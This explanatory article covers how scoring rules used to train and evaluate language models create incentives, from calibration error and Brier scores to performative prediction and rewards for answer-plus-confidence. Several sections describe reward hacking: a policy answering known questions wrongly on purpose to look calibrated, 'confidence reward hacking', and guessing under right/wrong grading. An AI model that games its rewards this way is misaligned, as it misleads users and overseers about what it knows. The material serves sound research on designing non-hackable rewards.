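# Per-item and aggregate scoring of AI outputs, and the incentives each creates

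## Scoring one answer and scoring many

People who train or test language models need to score the models' answers numerically. They can mark each answer on its own and average the marks, or they can compute one statistic from many answers together, such as how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Training on either kind of score changes how a model answers, and the two kinds sometimes encourage different behavior.

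A model has good *calibration* if, among the claims to which it gives probability q, a fraction q turn out true. Suppose a model answers 60 questions, marks every answer "80% sure", and gets all 60 right. It is underconfident, because 100% of its answers were right, not 80%. Now suppose it takes 15 more questions to which it knows the answers, gives wrong answers on purpose, and marks those "80% sure" as well. It now has 60 right out of 75, which is exactly 80%, so its calibration is perfect even though it has become less honest.

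The *Brier score* gives the opposite result. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At a stated probability of 80%, a right answer scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a wrong one scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

| What the model does | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Average Brier score |
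|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right, all at 80% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 60 right and 15 deliberately wrong, all at 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 75 right, all at 80% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 75 right, all at 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The deliberate errors bring the calibration gap to zero but make the average Brier score four times worse. In the last row, the model keeps its right answers and raises its confidence to match them, which is the desirable repair. This also brings the calibration gap to zero, so the two models cannot be distinguished by that figure alone.

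### From a score to a change in the model

A language model takes a *prompt* as input and returns a *response*. It writes the response one small piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it computes as it goes, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. For training purposes, the model is therefore a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

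Reinforcement learning assigns a number, the *reward*, to a response and trains the model, called the *policy*, toward responses with high reward. The reward may come from a program that checks a final answer against a key, or from a second model that imitates human judgments of quality. The usual training method is the *policy gradient*. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each update takes the direction in which to change the model's weights to make a sampled response more likely, and multiplies it by a single number for how good that response was. A positive number makes the response more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. The score affects the model only through this number. Kinds of responses that receive more reward become more frequent, so the policy doesn't need a description of the scoring rule or a plan for exploiting it.

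In practice, a trainer judges a response by how much better it scores than usual, so it needs an estimate of the usual score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a way to estimate this that takes little compute, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses from the model being trained (64 in that work), scores each one, and compares each score with the group's average, scaling the difference by the spread of the group's scores. Training then makes the responses that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that R1 might have influenced almost all reinforcement learning on language models so far that year.

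Ordinary GRPO samples responses in groups, but the checker marks each of the 64 responses without looking at the others, and the algorithm compares the scores afterwards. A trainer who already has 64 responses to one prompt can also easily score them jointly, and much recent work does.

### Per-item and aggregate scores

A *per-item score* depends only on one response and its outcome. Averaging Brier scores over a batch is still per-item scoring, because the average is the sum of the individual scores divided by the number of questions. The sum improves only if some of those scores improve. A wrong answer given with 80% confidence adds 0.64 to the sum, regardless of the other answers.

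A wrong answer has no fixed effect on calibration error, because the effect depends on the other answers in the set. Adding one wrong answer at 80% to the 60 right ones lowers the error from 0.200 to about 0.184, but adding the same answer to the finished set of 75 raises it from zero to about 0.011. Calibration error is therefore an *aggregate score*. Such a score is computed from several responses together and cannot be written as a sum of fixed scores for the individual responses.

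*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2025) gives an exact test for whether a score for several responses to one prompt can be reduced to a score for each response. Let $f(x, y_1, \dots, y_n)$ be a score for n independent responses to prompt x. If some function $g(x, y)$ of a single response does not change with the model's weights and has the same expected value as f under every policy, then ordinary reinforcement learning on g is enough. The average of n separate rewards meets this condition. If no such g exists, the value of a response depends on the other responses sampled with it. *Poly-EPO* (2026), which trains models to explore several lines of reasoning, accordingly gives all the responses in a set one shared reward.

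A case small enough to work by hand shows what changes. Say a question has two candidate answers, and by the model's lights A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The policy answers A with probability q. If each response earns 1 for being right, the expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is a straight line in q, and it is highest at q = 1: always answer A. Now draw two responses and pay 1 if at least one of them is right. The expected reward becomes

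$$0.6\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) + 0.4\,\bigl(1-q^2\bigr),$$

which is highest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.76, against 0.60 for always answering A. Any per-item score has an expected value that is a straight line in q, so it can never make a mixture strictly better than both pure choices. This score does, and the price is that 40% of the responses now give the answer that the model holds less likely.

### Several outcomes for one report, several reports for one score

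Two different arrangements both go by descriptions like "scoring on several samples". They have nearly opposite effects on honesty.

In one of them, a forecaster makes a single report and the scorer checks it against several outcomes. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) studies this arrangement, and its leading example is the variance, the usual measure of how widely a random quantity spreads. No score based on one outcome makes the true variance the best report. With two independent outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$, however, $\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2$ equals the variance on average, so the scorer can use the squared difference between the report $r$ and that quantity as the penalty. (For a fair coin, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the quantity is 0 half the time and ½ half the time, which averages to ¼, the coin's variance.) The extra outcome widens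 the range of questions for which honest reporting is the best strategy, but it is not always necessary. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) points out that squared error already makes the true mean the best report with only one outcome.

The other arrangement gives many reports a single score, so a forecaster can offset an error in one report with an error in another, which she couldn't do with only one report. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence made of blocks of three events: a fair coin flip, then something certain not to happen, then something certain to happen. An honest forecaster gives the probabilities ½, 0 and 1. Over many blocks the coin will rarely land heads exactly half the time, and most calibration measures penalize the discrepancy. A strategic forecaster can avoid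 this penalty by also giving ½ to an event whose outcome she knows. If the coin lands heads, she gives ½ for the second event, knowing that it will not happen. If it lands tails, she gives 0 for the second and ½ for the third, knowing that the third will happen. Each block then has exactly one event that happened and one that did not among those given ½, and the measured error is zero. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes this as an incentive to cancel earlier errors by mispredicting later events on purpose.

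So trades like the one with 60 and 15 are possible because the scorer pools reports, and how far a policy can take them depends on which reports the scorer pools.

### Three scopes of aggregation

The responses in a group are sampled independently from the same distribution for the same prompt. Training can therefore adjust only the probability of each answer, and cannot ensure that one sample answers A and the other answers B. In the two-response example, a guaranteed split would succeed every time, while the best independent policy succeeds 76% of the time.

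*Parallel Search with no Coordination* (Korman and Rodeh, 2017) shows how much this restriction slows a search in a problem that doesn't involve language models. Several searchers look for a treasure hidden in one of many boxes. If they can coordinate, each opens a different box at every step. If they all follow the same protocol and differ only in their coin flips, and every box is equally likely to hold the treasure, each can do no better than pick at random among the boxes it has not yet opened. The search then takes essentially twice as long as it would with coordination.

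Developers sometimes want to control how often a model gives each kind of answer. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) samples a group of responses to each prompt, counts how many fall into each category, such as the language of a solution, and rewards responses in the categories that fall short of a chosen target. Rewarding correctness alone did not provide this control. The starting model spread its solutions almost evenly over five languages, but after training for correctness it wrote mostly in Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and mostly in Spanish on another.

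A policy has far more room to coordinate its answers across different prompts, because it receives each prompt before it answers. It can behave one way on history questions and another way on chemistry questions by following a pattern stored in its weights, without seeing its other responses. A score that pools answers across prompts can therefore reward a policy for choosing which questions to sacrifice, as with the 15 wrong answers in the opening example.

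The strategic forecaster with her coin saw each outcome before making the next report. A policy that answers a batch of separate prompts sees no outcomes, so it cannot adjust later answers to offset earlier bad luck. It can learn to get about one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence wrong, but the actual share will vary around that from batch to batch.

**Comparison with other models.** A judge sees the policy's response next to an opponent's and picks the better one. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons the policy wins, and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes a prompt that tells a judge model to answer the question itself before deciding which of two assistants did better. If the judge and the opponent never change, each response has a fixed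 chance of winning, so the win rate is effectively a per-item score. This no longer holds when the opponent is also being trained or new rivals join a ranking, because the same response can then be likely to win one month and unlikely to win the next. The policy can't influence the opponent's responses, but it can adapt to patterns in them and to the judge's preferences.

### What counts as an honest report

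A model's report is *honest* if it gives the answer the model considers most likely, or states as its confidence the probability the model actually holds, regardless of the effect on the score. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of ways to elicit probabilities from experts, quotes Matheson and Winkler using the word this way in 1976, when they wrote that scoring rules exist to encourage an assessor "to make careful assessments and to be 'honest'". Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) use "truthful" in the same way in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. Their concern is with cases like a doctor who reports a tumor risk other than the one she believes because it will make her record look better calibrated.

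Unlike the doctor, a model need not have a motive, and "honest" implies no intent here. If wrong answers at 80% happen to raise the reward, the policy gradient makes them more common, whether or not the model has anything resembling a plan to deceive. "Holds" is also shorthand. In the theory, the model's probability is given, but an experimenter has to estimate it, for example from how often the model gets similar questions right when nothing rewards an error.

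The definition also doesn't apply where several answers are equally good. Kulkarni and colleagues use some prompts that ask for the name of one of the five oceans, and a policy that spreads its answers over all five is not dishonest when it gives any of them. The model that answers B four times in ten is different because it considers A more likely.

Per-item scoring alone can also make a model's answers dishonest while its confidences stay honest. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that a badly designed per-item reward can lead a model to answer some questions wrongly on purpose and attach a low confidence, which they call *confidence reward hacking*. The Brier score has this defect when it is the whole reward, even though it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that for a given answer, a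 model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.24 even if it states exactly 60%, but almost no penalty if it gives an answer that is surely wrong and states a confidence near zero. In the opening example, both the answers and the confidences in the 15 extra reports are dishonest, since the model gives answers it knows to be false and puts 80% on them.

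## What a scoring rule can elicit

A weather forecaster believes it will rain tomorrow with probability p. She can announce any probability q, and tomorrow it either rains (outcome 1) or stays dry (outcome 0). If she wants to minimize her expected penalty, the q she announces depends on the penalty formula.

### Three penalties for a stated probability

Under the Brier score she pays (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is

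$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Her announcement appears only in the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so she does best by announcing exactly what she believes. The Brier score is therefore *strictly proper*, meaning that the honest report is the only best one. Under a score that is merely proper, other reports may tie with it. The remaining term, p(1 − p), is the penalty that an honest forecaster still expects. It doesn't depend on her announcement, and it equals 0.25 for a coin flip and zero for a certainty.

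The logarithmic score charges −ln q if it rains and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q is

$$\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

This is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is again at q = p. Frongillo and Waggoner reach the same result in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* by showing that the extra penalty for announcing q instead of p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are equal. Developers use this score when they first train a language model to predict text. It is the cross-entropy loss of machine learning, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

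The absolute error |q − outcome| looks just as reasonable, but its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q. That is a straight line in q, so the lowest point is at one end. For a forecaster who believes 70%, the expected penalties are:

| Announced probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
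| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Scoring by absolute error rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty. If she believes an event has a 30% chance, her best report is 0%, and she is indifferent between reports only if she believes the chance is exactly 50%. A score equal to the probability she gave to the actual outcome has the same flaw, because for a yes-or-no event it is one minus the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, list this second score as intuitively appealing but improper.

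A proper scoring rule gives the honest report the best expected score, but a small lie can worsen that score only slightly. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and announces 75% adds only 0.0025 to her expected Brier penalty. On any single day, the lie lowers her penalty by 0.0275 if it rains and raises it by 0.0725 if it doesn't, so it takes many days to distinguish the lie's effect from luck. For the same reason, a policy that learns from sampled rewards has difficulty finding the exact optimum.

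### Where proper scores come from

There are infinitely many proper scores, and each can be built from a convex curve G (one that bends upward) over the probabilities from 0 to 1. A forecaster who announces q selects the tangent to the curve at q. Her reward is the height of that line at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is p, her expected reward is the line's height at p. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so her expected reward is at most G(p), and she gets that maximum by announcing p. The curve G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score.

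Gneiting and Raftery show that, conversely, every proper score comes from such a curve, apart from technical exceptions. They simplify a result that McCarthy published in 1956 and Savage developed in 1971. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s turned these scores into a general method for judging forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

The choice among proper scores still matters, and another representation in Gneiting and Raftery, due to Schervish, shows how. Suppose a road crew salts the road if the forecast probability of ice exceeds a threshold c. Needless salting incurs a loss of c, and failing to salt an icy road incurs a loss of 1 − c, so salting is the better choice exactly when the true probability of ice is above c. A proper score is a weighted sum of such losses over all thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold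 equally. The logarithmic score gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is very large near 0 and 1, so its penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty.

Adding proper scores over separate events gives another proper score, so an average Brier score is proper, but dividing scores can remove this property. Meteorologists often report a *skill score*, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's average penalty to that of a reference forecast, usually the historical frequency. Suppose it rains on 10% of days and the forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%. The reference forecast's Brier penalty is 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it doesn't, so her own error counts 81 times as heavily on a dry day. If tomorrow's forecast is the only one in the score, she does best by announcing about 0.5%. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1973 analysis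 by Murphy, who found that the gain from such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so in this case aggregating over a larger batch improves the incentive.

### Scores for things other than probabilities

People often want a single number summarizing a distribution, such as an average or a typical value, instead of the whole distribution. Consider a train that is on time with probability 0.6 and 30 minutes late with probability 0.4. An expert asked how late the train will be should answer 12 minutes (the mean) if the penalty is the squared error, and 0 (the median) if it is the absolute error. Both answers are honest, but they answer different questions, and the scoring rule determines which question the expert answers.

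*Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2018) gives the general definition. A *property* assigns a value to each probability distribution. A score *elicits* the property if, whatever distribution the reporter believes, the property's value is the only report with the lowest expected penalty. A property is *elicitable* if some score elicits it. Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median. When the outcome can only be 0 or 1, the median is also 0 or 1, so absolute error does not elicit the reporter's probability.

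A short argument rules out many properties. Write S(r, P) for the expected penalty of report r when the outcome follows distribution P, and suppose that the score elicits a property that has the same value t under two distributions P₀ and P₁. Mix them by drawing the outcome from P₁ with probability λ and from P₀ otherwise. The expected penalty under the mixture is

$$S(r,P_\lambda)=\lambda\,S(r,P_1)+(1-\lambda)\,S(r,P_0).$$

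Any report other than t raises both terms on the right, because t is the unique best report for each distribution. So t is also the unique best report for the mixture, and the property must have the value t there. The distributions that share a value must therefore form a convex set, which is a set that contains every mixture of its members. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, trace this condition to work by Osband in 1985 and cite Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008), *Eliciting properties of probability distributions*, for a proof.

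The variance fails the test. An outcome that is always 0 has variance 0, and so does an outcome that is always 1. An even mixture of the two is a fair coin flip, which has variance 0.25. A score that made 0 the best report for both certain outcomes would also make 0 the best report for the coin flip. So no score that uses only one outcome can elicit the variance.

A property can pass this test and still be impossible to elicit. The *mode* of a continuous quantity, the point where its probability density is highest, keeps its value when two distributions that share it are mixed, yet Frongillo and Waggoner report that Heinrich proved in 2014 that no score elicits it. When a question has a limited list of answers, however, plain accuracy can elicit the most likely one. If a response earns 1 for being right and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is the probability that it is right, so the most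 likely answer has the highest expected reward, with ties when two answers are equally likely. Accuracy therefore elicits the answer to which a model assigns the highest probability, but not the probability itself.

### More numbers or more outcomes

A scorer can get around the obstacle by asking for more than one number. The variance equals the mean of the squared outcome minus the square of the mean outcome. Squared error elicits both means, so the scorer can ask for them and calculate the variance. For the fair coin, the honest reports are 0.5 and 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25. Frongillo and Kash define a property's *elicitation complexity* as the smallest number of reports that suffices, which is 2 for the variance. The definition needs some restrictions on the reports, because otherwise a single number could encode an entire distribution in its digits.

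Bank regulators ran into this problem. *Expected Shortfall*, the average loss in a bank's worst cases (say, the worst 1% of days), isn't elicitable on its own, although *Value at Risk*, the loss at which those worst cases begin, is. Frongillo and Waggoner recount how Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that the two are elicitable as a pair, which gave regulators a sound way to check banks' risk figures against their actual losses.

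Other properties cannot be elicited with any finite number of reports. Brehmer and Strokorb show that many features of a distribution's extreme tail, such as how fast the probability of ever larger floods falls off, have this infinite elicitation complexity. Asking for the full distribution doesn't solve the problem, because under any proper score a forecast can be badly wrong about the tail and still score almost as well as the true distribution.

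The alternative is to keep one report and check it against more outcomes, as in the earlier penalty for a reported variance r and two independent outcomes:

$$\Bigl(r-\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2\Bigr)^2.$$

The average of (y₁ − y₂)² is the mean of y₁², plus the mean of y₂², minus twice the mean of y₁y₂. Because the outcomes are independent, the mean of y₁y₂ equals the square of the mean outcome, so the total is twice the variance. Half of (y₁ − y₂)² therefore averages to the variance, and squared error elicits that average, as it elicits any mean. For the fair coin, the expected penalty is 0.0625 for reporting the true variance of 0.25 and 0.125 for reporting zero.

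The convexity argument still holds, but it applies to whatever the scorer observes, and he now observes pairs. An equal mixture of "always 0" and "always 1" produces only (0, 0) and (1, 1), while two flips of a fair coin disagree half the time. The scorer can therefore tell the mixture and the coin apart by how often the outcomes in a pair disagree, which he couldn't do when he observed only one outcome.

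This can elicit information that no score on a single flip can. Suppose one forecaster knows that a coin is fair, while another knows that it has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Both are right to say 50% for the next flip. If we flip the same coin twice and ask for the variance, the first forecaster does best by reporting 0.25 and the second by reporting 0, since he is sure that the two flips will match. The idea of using two flips to learn how sure someone is about a coin inspired the theory of Casalaina-Martin and colleagues, who credit it to an earlier paper by Frongillo and others.

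Their theory describes how far scoring each report against more outcomes can reduce the quantity of numbers the report must contain. Ecologists measure the diversity of a region by the chance that two randomly chosen animals belong to the same species. With 1,000 species and one observed animal per report, a score can elicit that chance only by asking for the equivalent of the entire distribution, which takes 999 numbers. With two observed animals, a scorer can ask for the chance directly and compare it with 1 if the species match and 0 if they don't. Asking directly for the chance that k animals all match takes a minimum of k observations. Two outcomes are also too few to elicit the fourth central moment, which is like the variance but uses fourth powers instead of squares, and some properties cannot be elicited through a single reported number with any finite number of outcomes.

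Independent repetitions can be hard to get, because most data sets contain only one outcome for each set of circumstances. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues tried pairing neighboring data points as a substitute. In their simulation the outcome followed a sine wave plus noise of constant variance, and they fitted only straight lines. Given enough data, fitting the variance directly from pairs was far more accurate than fitting the mean and the mean square and combining them. They chose the set-up to suit the method, since a straight line could fit the variance exactly but not the other two quantities, so the result shows that the approach can work but doesn't measure its usual benefit.

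Extra constraints can make a second outcome necessary where one would normally be enough. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* concerns contracts that pay developers according to trial results. The payment must never be negative and must not make an ineffective product profitable on average, and no more generous contract may satisfy the same conditions. When outcomes can be any nonnegative number, a contract based on one observation can't meet these conditions and also elicit the mean, but one based on two independent observations can.

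In all these cases, even with the extra outcomes, the reporter still makes a single report, and the truth is still the only report with the lowest expected penalty. Calibration error pools many reports, so researchers have had to design measures of it that encourage truthful reporting.

The 64 responses that GRPO samples for a prompt don't provide this benefit. If the answer key contains one correct answer, they are 64 reports scored against a single outcome. They serve as repeated outcomes only for questions about the policy itself, such as how often two of its answers agree, and the policy can change the answers to those questions.

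### The reporter must not influence the event

Every result so far assumes that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is the person who asks for the forecast and pays for it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, find the assumption stated this way in McCarthy's 1956 paper. Later authors mostly took it for granted, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that the literature on honest prediction largely depends on it. Researchers call a prediction *performative* when it affects the outcome it is about.

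Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money, so a forecast of q changes the true probability to

$$f(q)=q-\tfrac32\,(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9).$$

The forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling, meaning that giving one makes the event's probability equal to it. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy could honestly give any of them. Substituting the formula into the Brier score gives the AI's expected score for each.

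| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster scores best by reporting 100%, which is false and makes a run almost certain. This happens because of the p(1 − p) term left over from the first derivation. The term didn't affect her incentives while she couldn't influence p, but once she can, she gains by making the event more predictable, even if her report is then somewhat inaccurate.

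Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, there are situations with exactly one self-fulfilling forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under mild conditions on how forecasts affect events, the best report short of complete certainty is almost never self-fulfilling. In their simulations with a version of the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. If the forecaster's influence is bounded, they can design scores for yes-or-no events that bring the best report as close as they like to an honest one, but they prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation, and offers a class of scores for yes-or-no events that does deter it.

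One remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing, which always works, whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half. No single forecast can then be right, because a high one prevents the infections and a low one lets them happen. A pair of forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can be right, because the forecast affects the infections only through the officials' decision. Ordinary proper scores can still fail to elicit this pair. The scorer sees only the outcome of the option the officials choose, so a forecaster can get a better score by steering them toward whichever option has the more predictable outcome.

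Boeken and colleagues' more general solution scores an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the distribution it brings about, which removes the reward for making outcomes predictable. For a yes-or-no event, two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, are enough to compute this estimate. If q is the forecast and p is the probability it brings about, the average of (q − y₁)(q − y₂) is (q − p)², which is the Brier penalty without its leftover term, p(1 − p). *Joint Scoring Rules* instead has several predictors compete in a zero-sum game.

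A language model judged on its own answers violates the assumption. The event is "this answer is correct", and the model writes the answer, so it has far more control over the event than the newspaper's AI has over the bank. It can nearly always produce an answer that is certain to be wrong. This control makes confidence reward hacking possible even under a proper score. Repeated checks don't help if the question has a fixed answer, because marking the same response against the key again gives the same result. The two outcomes are then equal (y₁ = y₂), and the two-outcome penalty reduces to the Brier score.

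The assumption holds when a model predicts text that somebody has already written, or estimates whether another system's answer is correct. It usually also holds for forecasts of elections or the weather. In those cases, a proper score makes the honest probability the best report. When a model chooses an answer and then states its confidence, the guarantee covers only the stated confidence.

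## Rewarding an answer together with its stated confidence

When a model gives an answer and states its confidence, the reward should favor both its best answer and an accurate report of its confidence. Per-item scoring does not guarantee either. The most common reward depends only on whether the answer is right, and some rewards that include confidence give a deliberate error a higher score than an honest attempt.

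### Guessing under right/wrong grading

Suppose a correct response earns 1, while a wrong response or "I don't know" earns 0. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can name a random date and be right about one time in 365, so its expected reward is about 0.003, compared with 0 for admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on hard exam questions.

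In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model believes. They assume a finite list of possible responses, at least one of which would earn the point. The responses' chances of being right then add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a chance above zero, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

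A guess can still be honest in the narrow sense that it is the answer the model rates most likely. But the model gains nothing by revealing that it is guessing, and it loses its chance of the point if it answers only "I don't know".

Even a model trained on error-free data would face questions it can't answer, because many facts are too rare to learn. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has learned only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on those questions, but developers usually judge that training by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular evaluations and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's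 o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

### Penalties and confidence thresholds

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. The size of the deduction determines how sure a candidate should be before answering. Pick a threshold t, and give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has the expected score

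$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. A model with a 30% chance of being right expects −0.4 at the 50% threshold, so it should abstain. Giving t for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer produces the same choices.

The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring in the question itself. They tested the idea on four models released in 2025, using a simple method for reducing errors in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds that its answers disagree. The table gives scores without and with this check.

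| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models when looking only at accuracy, but adopt it for all four when using the stated penalty. Without the check, stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. The experiment involved no training, so it shows which method a developer would choose but not what a model would learn. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold.

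Under a single threshold t, even a well-behaved model's decision to answer shows only that its confidence is above t. A trainer who wants to know how confident the model is has to ask it for a number and score that number.

### Correctness minus the Brier score

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for both its answer and its stated confidence, using a method called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer and states a confidence q. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which comes to 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

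Their theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the model does best by stating the true probability p that the answer is right, because the Brier score is proper. And among answers with honest confidences, the one most likely to be right earns the most. The expected reward of an honest report is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2,$$

which rises with p. A comparison of the extremes shows why deliberate errors don't help. A right answer never earns less than 0, even at zero confidence, and a wrong answer never earns more than 0.

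The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can't replace the Brier score here. With a bonus of 1 for correctness, a right answer would score 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). A model that honestly states 1% confidence would therefore score 1 − 4.61 = −3.61 if its answer is right, but only −0.01 if it is wrong. A larger bonus only moves the problem to lower confidences, because −ln q grows without limit as q approaches zero. Damani and colleagues show that the theorem extends to bounded proper scores, provided the bonus for correctness is large enough.

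The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained with GRPO on a modified version of HotpotQA. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. The modified version removes two of the ten paragraphs, including none, one or both of the useful ones, so the model has to notice what is missing. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training for correctness, and with a second model trained to estimate whether the first model's answers were right. ECE (expected calibration error) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

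| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other test sets | ECE, six other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the questions used for training, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated calibration error. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the error remained substantial with RLCR, but training for correctness alone increased it. On a collection of mathematics tests, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

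The second model can't cause the answers it judges to be wrong, so any proper score is safe for training it. However, training and running two large models is expensive.

### When a deliberate error earns more

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards have the protection that RLCR has. They allow any pair of functions, with f(c) the reward for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They call the pair *non-hackable* if it meets three conditions:

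- *Interpretability:* f rises with confidence and g falls, so confidence helps a right answer and hurts a wrong one.
- *Proper scoring:* a model that has probability p of being right gets its best expected reward by stating c = p.
- *Best effort:* the expected reward of an honest report rises with p, so a better chance of being right always earns more.

There is a quick way to check the last condition. The expected reward for stating c is p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c). If honesty is best, its slope in c must be zero at c = p, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. An honest report earns p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). When we differentiate this with respect to p, the terms with f′ and g′ cancel for the reason just given, and the slope is

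$$f(p)-g(p).$$

A higher chance of being right therefore raises the expected reward wherever a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. As confidence increases, the reward for a right answer, f, rises and the reward for a wrong one, g, falls. The gap between them is smallest at zero confidence, so a trainer only needs to check that a right answer earns more there.

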